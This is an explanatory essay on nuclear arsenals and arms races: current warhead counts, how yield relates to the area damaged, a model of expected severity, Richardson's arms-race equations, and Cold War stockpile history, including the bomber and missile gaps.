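# Nuclear arms races and the severity of nuclear war

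## Warhead counts and what severity means

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Most of them are enlarging their arsenals or plan to, and New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. Larger arsenals might make a nuclear war more likely, and they might also make it more severe if it happened. Whether more warheads would mean more deaths depends on what happens to each warhead between the day a state acquires it and the day, if ever, it explodes.

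### Warheads, yields and launchers

The simplest nuclear weapon is a fission bomb, which splits nuclei of uranium or plutonium. In a thermonuclear warhead, or hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb (the primary) compresses and ignites a second stage (the secondary), where fusion and further fission release far more energy. A weapon's yield is the energy of its explosion, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons) of TNT equivalent. The Hiroshima bomb of 1945 yielded about 15 kilotons, and Castle Bravo, the largest American test, yielded about a thousand times as much.

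The distance at which a nuclear blast does a given kind of damage rises with the cube root of its yield, so the damaged area rises with the yield to the power of two-thirds. A bomb a thousand times as powerful damages only about a hundred times as much ground. Naval Gazing, a military blog sceptical of worst-case claims about nuclear war, estimates that a 455-kiloton American W88 warhead exploding in the air would severely damage typical buildings out to 3.3 miles, an area of about 34 square miles. The cube-root rule gives about 12 square miles for the 90-kiloton W76-1, the most common warhead on American submarines, so two warheads that each add one to the count can differ almost threefold in the area they damage.

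Yields fell because weapons became more accurate. A warhead destroys a missile silo or a bunker only if it lands close enough to crush it, and that distance also grows with the cube root of yield. A missile that halves its typical miss distance can therefore do the same job with an eighth of the yield. According to Kristensen and Korda's (2026) *World nuclear forces*, the survey of arsenals in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), China's older, less accurate missiles carried megaton warheads, while its newer long-range missiles probably carry mostly warheads of several hundred kilotons. The American B61-12 bomb has a guided tail kit, so it can also use lower yields, which produce less radioactive fallout.

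Smaller warheads are also lighter, so one missile can carry several and send each to a different target. Such a missile is called a MIRV, short for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle". China's DF-5A missile carries a single multi-megaton warhead, while the later DF-5B carries up to five smaller ones. Lower yields per warhead therefore do not guarantee less harm. Ten 100-kiloton warheads have the same total yield as a single one-megaton warhead but can flatten about twice the area.

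Naval Gazing puts the yield of most strategic warheads today between 300 and 500 kilotons, which is too high. In Kristensen and Korda's tables, only about a third of American strategic warheads fall in that range, and most Russian ones yield 250 kilotons or less.

"Strategic" weapons are meant for an opponent's cities, bases and industry, usually at long range, and are carried by three kinds of launcher. Intercontinental ballistic missiles are kept in fixed silos or on trucks. The United States has 400, all in silos, whose positions an opponent can learn. Ballistic-missile submarines are much harder to find once at sea, and the 14 American boats can carry up to 280 missiles. Bombers drop bombs or release cruise missiles, and the United States has 65 with a nuclear role. They are slow, and vulnerable on the ground, but their crews can turn back. Non-strategic or "tactical" weapons are for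 use on or near a battlefield, but have no agreed definition. Russia has about 1,794 of them, in storage, and the United States has about 200.

### Four ways to count

Public arguments about arsenals often go wrong because people mix up four numbers. The **total inventory** is every warhead a state has, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The **military stockpile** includes only warheads held for possible use, whether deployed or in storage. **Deployed warheads** are on missiles or at bomber bases, ready for use at short notice. Some of these are on **high alert**, on missiles that crews could launch within minutes.

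Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 the total inventory was 12,187 warheads. About 9,745 were in the stockpile, about 4,012 were deployed, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Nearly all the warheads on high alert belonged to Russia or the United States, with smaller numbers belonging to France and Britain.

| State | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
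|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 0 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | n/a | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | n/a | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | n/a | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | n/a | 60 |
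| **World** | **4,012** | **5,733** | **9,745** | **2,442** | **12,187** |

Whether the world's nuclear arsenal is growing or shrinking can depend on whether retired warheads are counted. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the total inventory fell by 54 warheads because Russia and the United States continued dismantling old ones, while the stockpile rose by about 130. The stockpile is the better guide to the harm a war could do because it excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Popular charts can mix the two counts. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) excludes retired warheads from its national figures but includes them in its global total, so the national figures do not add up to the total.

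Russia accounts for 91 of the 130-warhead rise, but Kristensen and Korda attribute that increase largely to their own reassessment of Russia's non-strategic weapons. China added about 20 warheads, and India and North Korea added about 10 each.

### How good the counts are

Only the United States, Britain and France have declared the size of their stockpiles. Analysts estimate the others from budgets, parades, satellite photographs, intelligence statements, leaks and private conversations with officials. A state's stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium limit how many warheads it could have built, but SIPRI warns against estimating its arsenal by dividing the material by the amount one bomb needs, because states keep some in reserve and warhead designs differ. That method is one source of the common claim that Israel has 200 to 400 warheads. SIPRI estimates about 90.

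The American figure is the firmest. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) records that Washington declassified a stockpile of 3,748 warheads for September 2023, and the current estimate subtracts later retirements. Russia's stockpile is harder to estimate. Under New START, the two countries exchanged totals of deployed strategic warheads and launchers, and analysts used those totals to estimate how many warheads each type of missile carried. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Its last published figures, for September 2022, were 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate 1,796 deployed strategic warheads. Much of the gap arises because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, whereas they count the roughly 200 weapons stored at bomber bases. They expect confidence in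 such estimates to decline now that the treaty and its data are gone.

In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads. It was the first such American disclosure in more than three decades, and it led Kristensen and colleagues to raise their estimate of Russia's non-strategic weapons. They still put the total nearer 4,400. The 200-warhead difference is less than five per cent of the stockpile and involves weapons in storage, so it would matter little in the opening hours of a war.

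China's warhead count is uncertain for a different reason. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) can reach the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to new missile silos. It accepts a total of about 620, but notes that nearly all Chinese warheads appear to be in storage away from their launchers. Past American projections for China give some reason for caution about present ones. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 460 warheads by 2020, but the Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s.

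### Severity and expected severity

The severity of a nuclear war is the harm it would do if it happened. It is usually measured in deaths, but that measure is incomplete. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory argues that a full assessment would also include injuries, wrecked infrastructure and harm to later generations. He also points out that American researchers concentrated on the effects military planners needed to know about, such as blast and ground shock, and did much less work on fire and the failure of power or transport. Estimates of deaths are skewed in the same way because they rely on this research.

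Wars could differ enormously in size. Scouras describes a spectrum that runs from a single detonation in a remote area to a large-scale exchange. No one number describes "a nuclear war", so the sensible quantity is an average over the wars that might occur, each weighted by its probability:

$$\text{Expected severity} = \sum_{n \geq 1} P(n \mid \text{war}) \times D(n)$$

Here $n$ is the total number of warheads that explode across all sides. $P(n \mid \text{war})$ is the probability that exactly $n$ warheads explode, given that a nuclear war has happened, and $D(n)$ is the number of deaths that $n$ explosions would cause, averaged over the places where the warheads might fall.

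In an invented example of the formula, 70 per cent of possible wars involve 10 explosions and kill 1 million people, 20 per cent involve 100 and kill 10 million, and 10 per cent involve 1,000 and kill 120 million. Expected severity is 0.7 + 2 + 12 = 14.7 million deaths, and over four-fifths of it comes from the least likely war. If both sides double their arsenals, so that the largest war has 2,000 explosions and kills 150 million, expected severity rises to 17.7 million, about a fifth more. If the bigger arsenals also make the largest war twice as likely, and the smallest war less likely by the same amount, it rises to 32.6 million. In this example, the shift in probabilities raises expected severity much more than the extra explosions do.

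Arsenal size is not a term in the formula, but it sets the maximum $n$ and may change the odds of wars below that maximum. Much of the disagreement is about this second effect.

Multiplying the probability of war, a separate factor, by its expected severity gives expected deaths, the broader quantity that people often mean by "nuclear risk". Expert opinion is close to useless for estimating the probability. When US Senator Richard Lugar's office asked experts in 2005 for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the next ten years, the 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Scouras raises the possibility that making war less destructive would make it more likely, because fear of the consequences helps deter it.

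A rise in expected severity alone does not show that an arms race has done harm. If larger arsenals prevented some small nuclear wars and did nothing else, the average severity of the remaining wars would rise even though fewer people died.

### From warheads owned to people killed

Scouras traces American forces from the total number of warheads down to those that would arrive on Russian targets, and argues that deterrence rests on the last figure. The same steps govern severity. For each side, the number of explosions is roughly

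$$n = W \times d \times s \times u \times a$$

where $W$ is the military stockpile, $d$ the share deployed, $s$ the share of those that survive enemy attack, $u$ the share of the survivors that leaders decide to launch, and $a$ the share of those launched that arrive and explode. The last term covers both missiles that fail and warheads that a missile defence stops. (Leakage is the share of attacking warheads that get past the defence.) For a first strike, an attack meant to disarm the opponent, $s$ is close to 1. For a second strike, the retaliation with whatever is left, it may be far lower.

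Britain's small, simple force is a convenient example. Britain has about 225 warheads, of which about 120 are available for its three working submarines. Only the one submarine normally at sea, with about 40 warheads, would be likely to survive a surprise attack on the ports. If four in five of those warheads worked and got through, a guess for illustration, 32 would explode. With enough warning to send all three submarines to sea, 96 would explode at the same rate.

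In 2021 the British government raised its ceiling to 260 warheads. The effect on the surprise-attack figure depends on where the additional 35 go. If they went into storage, the figure would still be 32. If instead the navy went back to loading 48 warheads on each submarine, as it once did, the figure would be about 38.

Governments build some warheads to make up for expected losses. A government that expects an enemy to destroy half its force may build twice as many warheads so that it can still deliver the same number in retaliation. The extra warheads would increase the number delivered if the government fired first or if the enemy's attack went badly. In a war that lasted weeks, crews could also load stored warheads on surviving launchers. Naval Gazing, in its sketch of an all-out war, assumes that surviving reserves would roughly replace the warheads that failed or were shot down.

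The number of deaths from a nuclear explosion depends on the target. Counterforce strikes target the opponent's nuclear and other military forces, while countervalue strikes target cities and industry. To attack a silo, planners would probably detonate a W88 at ground level, which cuts the radius of severe damage to ordinary buildings from 3.3 miles for an air burst to 2.1 miles. Much of that area would be empty prairie, but the fallout downwind would be far worse than from an air burst. The same warhead detonated over a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Because the number of large cities is limited, attacks on them eventually reach saturation, the point at which more warheads add little harm.

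Having more warheads makes a war worse only if the increase carries through each of these steps. A partial offset at any step, such as a modest missile defence, weakens the effect, and a complete offset, such as an enemy destroying all the new warheads in their bunker, cancels it for that war.

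## What an arms race is and what drives one

The size of a state's stockpile, the W in the formula for explosions, depends partly on what its rivals own. Governments and scholars have no common definition of a nuclear arms race. *Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley 2025), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses the term for a competitive build-up of nuclear weapons, and of the forces that deliver them, among antagonistic states. The build-up is competitive in that at least two states are building up, each regards the other as a possible enemy, and each state's build-up is partly a cause of the other's.

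The causal condition, that each state would have built less if the other had, is the hard one to check. Two arsenals growing side by side do not prove it. The economist Ron Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), points out that both could be growing because each country has its own military-industrial lobby, or because both are responding to a third state.

Modernization replaces old weapons with new ones. If the United States replaced 400 silo missiles because they were wearing out, its stockpile need not change and Russia would not be the cause. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernizing, so the term "arms race" would be useless if it covered every replacement. Modernization becomes part of a race when the new weapon can do something the old one could not, such as destroy silos, and the rival responds. A domestic build-up adds warheads, as an arms race does,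 but for reasons unrelated to the rival, such as keeping a factory open or pleasing the air force. In practice, governments have mixed motives for most programmes.

### Why states build

Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, gave the best-known account of what drives an arms race in his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, delivered in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He argued that any build-up by one superpower, or even a realistic prospect of one, would trigger a reaction by the other, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuels an arms race (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Action, Reaction*, Arms Control Wonk, 2014). The reactions result from cautious planning. McNamara said that planners must assume a "worst plausible case" and be able to cope with it. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, although by his figures 400 delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy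 over a third of its population and half its industry. Much of the difference was insurance against the worst case. If Soviet planners were equally cautious, they would have to treat that insurance as part of the threat and buy more weapons themselves.

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in a 1978 essay, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, why arms races can happen even when neither side wants to attack. The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. Nuclear weapons should make it milder, because a state that can retaliate after any attack is safe even if its rival has more warheads, so it need not match them. The dilemma returns when a rival acquires something that threatens the state's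 ability to retaliate, such as warheads accurate enough to destroy its missile silos or a missile defence over the rival's cities. For this reason, many arms controllers since the 1960s have held that defending one's own population can be a threatening act.

Other explanations focus on causes within each country. In 1974 the congressman Les Aspin said that the Pentagon's real competition was between the Army and the Navy, never with the Soviet Union. The strategist Colin Gray, in *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), cites the MX, a large American missile. The Soviet threat was the official justification, but the planned force of 200 was a compromise between the Air Force and a senator who did not want enough missiles to threaten Soviet silos. Gray thought that five-year plans and a commitment to full employment kept Soviet design bureaus busy regardless of what the United States did.

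McNamara also spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear technology. He argued that if a weapon works well, people in many places press to buy far more of it than prudence requires. This claim is about technology and could hold even without a rival. Many projects have been exceptions. For example, the United States spent ten years on a nuclear-powered aircraft and nine on the XB-70 bomber, then cancelled both.

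Finally, a state may build weapons because it wants to be ahead. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified documents, concludes from records of the middle Cold War that neither superpower was willing to be inferior and both sought an advantage. Gray believed that Soviet leaders wanted as much military superiority as their competitors would allow, partly for political leverage and partly because they hoped to limit the damage to their country by destroying American weapons before they could be launched.

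The explanations differ most on what happens when one state holds back. If fear is the main driver, its rival should build less. If the rival's build-up has domestic causes, restraint will make no difference, and if the rival wants superiority, restraint gives it a chance to get ahead.

### Objections to action and reaction

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, made the most detailed attack on McNamara's account in two 1974 articles. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, he argued that the account depends on the United States regularly overestimating Soviet forces. He tested this against 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that defense secretaries had given Congress. In 49 cases the Soviet Union deployed more than the middle of the predicted range, and in 42 it deployed more than the top.

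The sequel, *Rivals, But No "Race"*, added that annual American spending on strategic forces, in constant dollars, had fallen from peaks above $19 billion around 1960 to $6.8 billion in 1974. The number of offensive strategic warheads had risen by about half since the late 1950s, but their average yield had fallen by a factor of four and a half. By the two-thirds rule, the area they could destroy had nearly halved. Wohlstetter thought it made no sense to call this a race when the two sides were moving in different directions.

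He also objected on logical grounds, because a large threat can discourage a response. McNamara himself rejected a heavy missile defence of American cities because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it, so in that case an action led to inaction. If "reaction" includes doing less or doing nothing, then "action-reaction" fits every possible outcome and cannot explain why a particular one occurred.

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two arms control advocates, replied in the same issue that Wohlstetter had picked the one category in which American estimates were too low. They argued that Washington had overestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have MIRVs and how widely it would deploy missile defences, and that those estimates had justified new American weapons. According to Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official broadly sympathetic to Wohlstetter, American analysts at one point expected about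 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 there were fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The United States had by then put MIRVs on its missiles, partly to get through the defence it expected. Nitze thought the MIRVs were one reason the Soviet Union gave up on the defence.

Wohlstetter's figures refute the claim that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces and always overspent. They do not show that Soviet forces had no effect on American ones, and he says the shift from bombs to missiles was basically a response to the growth of Soviet air defences. His warhead counts and yields also stop in 1972, early in the deployment of MIRVs.

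Gray objects that a major weapon takes about ten years to develop, so neither side can respond to the other's programmes one by one, because the weapon it wants to counter may not yet exist. He adds that Soviet military spending grew by about 4 per cent a year under Leonid Brezhnev, roughly in line with the economy, while American spending rose and fell. But a ten-year lag delays a reaction without preventing it, and Gray admits that there was almost no direct evidence of Soviet motives. He also accepts that large changes in one side's total effort eventually affect the other's, and that forces adapt their tactics to particular enemy weapons.

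Paul C. Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms control negotiator, answered Wohlstetter in an essay, "Apes on a Treadmill". *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019), by Warnke's grandson, recounts that Warnke thought a numerical lead had no military or political use. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its programmes and continue the restraint only if Moscow responded in kind. Gray quotes evidence against this from Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, who observed that Soviet budgets had risen both when American budgets rose and when they fell.

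Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, take up Wohlstetter's and Gray's case against people who oppose new American weapons because they think the weapons would provoke an arms race. The evidence fits a loose version of action and reaction, in which rivals affect each other's overall effort slowly and unevenly, much better than a strict version, in which each weapon leads the other side to build one in response.

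### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the loose version down as mathematics. If x and y are the arms of two countries, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The terms ky and lx are each country's reaction to the other's weapons. The terms ax and by are "fatigue", the amount by which the cost and upkeep of a country's own arsenal slow further building. The constants g and h are "grievance", the building each country would do out of hostility or ambition even if neither had any weapons.

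Growth stops where both rates are zero, which happens at

$$x^* = \frac{bg + kh}{ab - kl} \qquad\qquad y^* = \frac{ah + lg}{ab - kl}$$

If both grievances are positive, the two arsenals settle at these levels when ab is greater than kl, meaning fatigue outweighs reaction. If kl is greater than ab, both arsenals grow without limit.

Suppose the two countries are identical, with k = 0.4 and a = 0.5 per year and g = 100 warheads per year. When both have x warheads, each arsenal grows by 100 − 0.1x warheads per year. At 600 warheads, each country adds 40 a year; at 1,000, neither adds any; and at 1,200, each loses 20 a year. Both settle at 100/(0.5 − 0.4) = 1,000. Without any reaction (k = 0), each would settle at 200, so the race accounts for 800 of each country's 1,000 warheads.

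Raising k to 0.45 halves a − k, and both sides settle at 2,000 warheads. A one-eighth increase in the strength of the reaction therefore doubles the arsenals. At k = 0.6, each arsenal grows by 100 + 0.1x a year without limit. Two countries that started with 1,000 warheads each would have 3,000 each after about seven years and 7,000 each after about fourteen.

In the model, if the two countries scrapped all their warheads but k, a and g stayed the same, they would start rebuilding at 100 a year and head back to 1,000. The model also lends some support to Warnke. Stability depends on the product kl, so one country can prevent a runaway race by reacting less strongly, although it ends up with fewer weapons than its rival. If one country has a reaction of 0.6 and the other 0.3, for example, their arsenals settle at about 1,570 and 1,140 warheads.

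*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) shows that delayed reactions can destabilize an otherwise stable arms race. When every response lags by the same period, ab > kl no longer guarantees stability. For k = 0.4 and a = 0.5, their formula limits the delay to about 1.75 years, far less than Gray's ten. Beyond that limit, the two sides overshoot and swing around the 1,000 level, taking turns in the lead.

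They interpret the limit as a reaction time beyond which peace is impossible. That goes too far, because nothing in the equations represents a decision to fight. The result also depends on each country responding late to its own arsenal as well as to its rival's. If each government responded immediately to the cost of its own weapons and only its information about the rival's arsenal were out of date, ab > kl would still guarantee stability.

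The model leaves out a great deal:

- Governments in it do not plan. Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think".
- There is no budget limit beyond the fatigue term. Wohlstetter mocked a 1958 study in which the West might need half a million missiles, at a cost greater than its national income. A real government would stop long before that.
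- A bigger threat always produces more building, so the model cannot represent McNamara giving up on a heavy defence.
- One number stands for each arsenal, so a more accurate missile or a better-hidden submarine does not register.

The Richardson model also fits the data poorly. Smith reports limited evidence of stable Richardson equations in military spending. India and Pakistan looked like the best case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both tested nuclear weapons. The model is useful for showing that a small change in how strongly states react to each other could produce a large change in arsenals, but it is not good at forecasting their size.

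### Stability in a race and stability in a crisis

Two countries can reach a stable solution to Richardson's equations and still be in danger of war. Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by building more weapons, while crisis stability means that neither gains by striking first in a crisis. Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), thought the worst confrontation was one in which each side believes it will win if it is quick and lose if it is slow. Countries with small arsenals that never grow could be in that position if each kept its weapons at a few unprotected airfields.

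A missile defence around silos improves crisis stability, because it makes striking first less attractive, but worsens arms-race stability, because it gives a potential attacker a reason to build more warheads. Suppose a country has 100 missiles in silos, and each attacking warhead that arrives has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. An attacker who sends two warheads at each silo, 200 in all, leaves about four missiles. If a defence stops half the incoming warheads, the same attack leaves 36. To get back to about four survivors, the attacker would need some 600 warheads, 400 more than before.

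The attacker may also be unable to tell whether the interceptors could protect cities. The University of Toronto's *18 September 1967* reproduces McNamara's warning that a heavy defence of the whole United States would strongly motivate the Soviet Union to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out.

An enemy cannot destroy missiles on hidden submarines by striking first, and it gains little by building more warheads to aim at them.

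### Why three rivals are harder to balance

If a third identical country joins the example with k = 0.4 and a = 0.5, and each country reacts to both of the others, each arsenal grows at 100 + 0.3x and the race has no ceiling. Any two of these countries alone would have settled at 1,000 warheads each. With a weaker reaction of k = 0.2, two countries would settle at about 333 warheads each and three at 1,000 each.

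This assumes that each country adds its rivals' arsenals together. In *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race* (Hunter, 1980), the race among three mutual enemies grows without limit for the same reason, since each fears that the other two will form an alliance. If three countries each insist on matching the other two combined, they can all be satisfied only when none of them has any weapons.

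Caughley describes a less extreme version, in which the United States might want more warheads than it would need against Russia alone, while Russia and China each insist on roughly matching it. If the United States insisted on equality with the two combined, and each of them had 1,500 warheads, it would build up to 3,000. Russia and China would then each build up to 3,000, and the United States would want 6,000. The spiral does not start if the United States wants only enough surviving warheads to retaliate against both, and how many is enough depends on what it plans to hit.

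Two countries can also be capable of a disarming first strike together that neither could carry out alone. If a state's forces present 600 fixed targets and an attacker needs two warheads for each, a rival with 1,000 warheads cannot disarm it, but two such rivals acting together could. They would have to trust each other a great deal to try. A third country can also discourage a first strike, since a state that fires most of its missiles at one rival is left vulnerable to the other. That risk also gives the state a reason to keep a larger reserve.

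Alignments change, too. Krepon, on Arms Control Wonk (2015), argues that the triangle of the United States, the Soviet Union and China was especially unstable during the Cold War because allegiances shifted. One state may consider the balance adequate while the other two are hostile to each other, but inadequate once they become friends, even if nobody has built another warhead. Founders Pledge's *Is this a new nuclear arms race?* quotes Admiral Charles Richard, who compared the problem to orbits in 2022, when he headed US Strategic Command. He said that some two-body orbits are stable without steering, but no three-body orbits are. The comparison is loose because governments can negotiate limits. But a limit that suits two governments may stop suiting them if the third builds more weapons.

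## How the American and Soviet stockpiles rose and fell

During the Cold War, most of the growth in the American stockpile came between 1955 and 1965, when the Soviet Union had far fewer warheads. Most of the Soviet growth came after 1967, when the American stockpile was past its peak, and it continued for about eight years after the Soviet stockpile became the larger one. This doesn't fit an arms race in which each side mainly copied the other, because the two stockpiles should then have risen together, and the side that was behind should have stopped once it caught up.

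| Year | American warheads | American megatons | Soviet warheads (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 10 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,605 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 12,825 | 3,322 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 | 8,339 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 5,721 | 25,393 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 5,415 | 45,000 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 4,519 | 37,000 |

The official American figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994) and, for warheads from 1962 on, its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reprints in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

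The Soviet figure for 1986 is the least certain. It is 5,800 warheads higher than the 1985 figure, but the estimates had been rising by only about 1,750 a year, so much of the jump probably reflects new information. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) put the Soviet peak at about 40,700. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the world total peaked in 1986 at about 70,300 warheads. With Carnegie's Soviet figure, that total would be about 66,000.

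### The American surge

In 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the United States had 170 warheads. The test and then the Korean War led President Truman to order a large expansion of the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. By 1960 American factories were building at least 7,178 warheads a year.

The United States built the new plants in response to the Soviet Union, but the number of warheads they produced had little to do with the number of Soviet warheads. In 1960 the United States had nearly twelve warheads for every Soviet one, and it added 12,600 more by 1967.

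Most of the warheads were tactical. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists 7,211 strategic and 20,085 non-strategic warheads for 1962 in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*. The US government saw battlefield weapons as a cheap way to make up for the Soviet advantage in troops and tanks in Europe. The Army, Navy and Air Force each wanted their own, and they got nuclear artillery shells, depth charges and anti-aircraft rockets. The build-up continued under McNamara, who later warned of "mad momentum". According to a headline in Unredacted's *7,000 Warheads in NATO's Forces* (2015), he said the number of warheads in those forces had doubled in five years.

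The American surge was therefore partly a reaction, but more to the Soviet army than to Soviet warheads. Rivalry among the services and the capacity of the new plants explain its size better than anything the Soviet Union was building. The next few years also count against the idea that each country was matching the other's stockpile. Between 1967 and 1970 the American stockpile fell by about 5,200 warheads, with no treaty requiring it, while the Soviet stockpile grew by about 1,100 a year.

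### Why megatonnage fell first

American megatonnage peaked in 1960, seven years before the warhead count. In 1961 it fell by almost half, to 10,948 megatons, while the count rose by about 3,600. This was possible because a few very large bombs held much of the total. NTI's *Megatonnage of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* lists more than 500 B-41 bombs of 25 megatons, deployed between 1960 and 1976. At full yield, 500 of them would total 12,500 megatons, more than the official figure for the entire stockpile in any year after 1967, so the Air Force must have retired many of them early or kept some at lower yields.

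More accurate missiles needed less yield, and the tactical weapons being added to the stockpile were also mostly small. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) reports that the average American yield fell from more than a megaton to just over 200 kilotons. The Soviet stockpile had considerably more total megatonnage than the American one in the later Cold War.

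Destructive power fell less than megatonnage did. Replacing one 10-megaton bomb with ten 200-kiloton missile warheads cuts megatonnage by 80 per cent but, by the two-thirds rule, cuts the area the weapons could damage by only about a quarter.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Twice in the 1950s Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. The first scare began with an air display in 1955. As the CIA recounts in *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, and analysts inferred a fleet of up to 40. American estimates of Soviet bomber production stayed too high until the end of 1957. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and turned to missiles.

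In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them. The White House could then refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s to "catch up", so better information stopped at least part of the American reaction to Soviet bombers.

The missile gap lasted longer. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, describe how analysts there accepted the claim as fact that June. They also compare the forecasts that the intelligence agencies agreed around the end of that year with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

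| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of their cumbersome first missile and wait for a better one. They kept seeing test flights and reasoned that the missile was going into service. They also disagreed about whether to estimate what the Soviet Union intended to build or what it could build. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union intended to build. Many senators were unconvinced. A planner who prepares for McNamara's "worst plausible case" estimates what the other side could build, which will nearly always give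 the larger number.

By September 1961 the agencies had much better evidence. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate that the State Department later published, put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Even that was too high for mid-1961, but its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 was right. The Air Force dissented again, estimating that the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

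The Air Force would operate the American missiles, and its long-term forecasts were the highest each time, as the domestic explanation of arms racing would predict, though its officers may have sincerely believed that Moscow was seeking superiority. McNamara's explanation accounts for the Kennedy administration's decision to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though it had known since its first year that the missile gap did not exist. He said in his 1967 speech that the decision had rested on what the Soviet Union was able to build, and that the United States would have built fewer missiles if it had known Soviet plans.

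Khrushchev's exaggerated claims of Soviet strength therefore backfired, and he ended up facing a larger American missile force than he might have otherwise.

### The Soviet build-up after Cuba

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental launchers. It had far more medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. Placing some in Cuba would have brought American cities into range cheaply, but Khrushchev had to remove them.

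The Cuban missile crisis probably made the Soviet missile build-up larger, but it did not start it. The usual account is that the crisis made Soviet leaders resolve never to be so weak again, and the number of launchers did rise steeply afterwards. There were 91 in mid-1963, American analysts estimated 205 to 235 a year later in a *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department, and there were more than 1,500 by 1972. But in the 1961 estimate, analysts had already dated the urgent development of the second-generation missile to about 1958 and judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers. American analysts still had no evidence of an attempt to match American intercontinental numbers when they wrote *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963), five months after the crisis.

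Until the late 1970s, catching up with the United States explains the Soviet buildup well enough. After that, the Soviet stockpile kept growing, from about 25,000 warheads in 1978 to more than 40,000 in 1986, while the American stockpile stayed at about 23,000 to 24,000. Many Americans concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to win a nuclear war by destroying American missiles in their silos.

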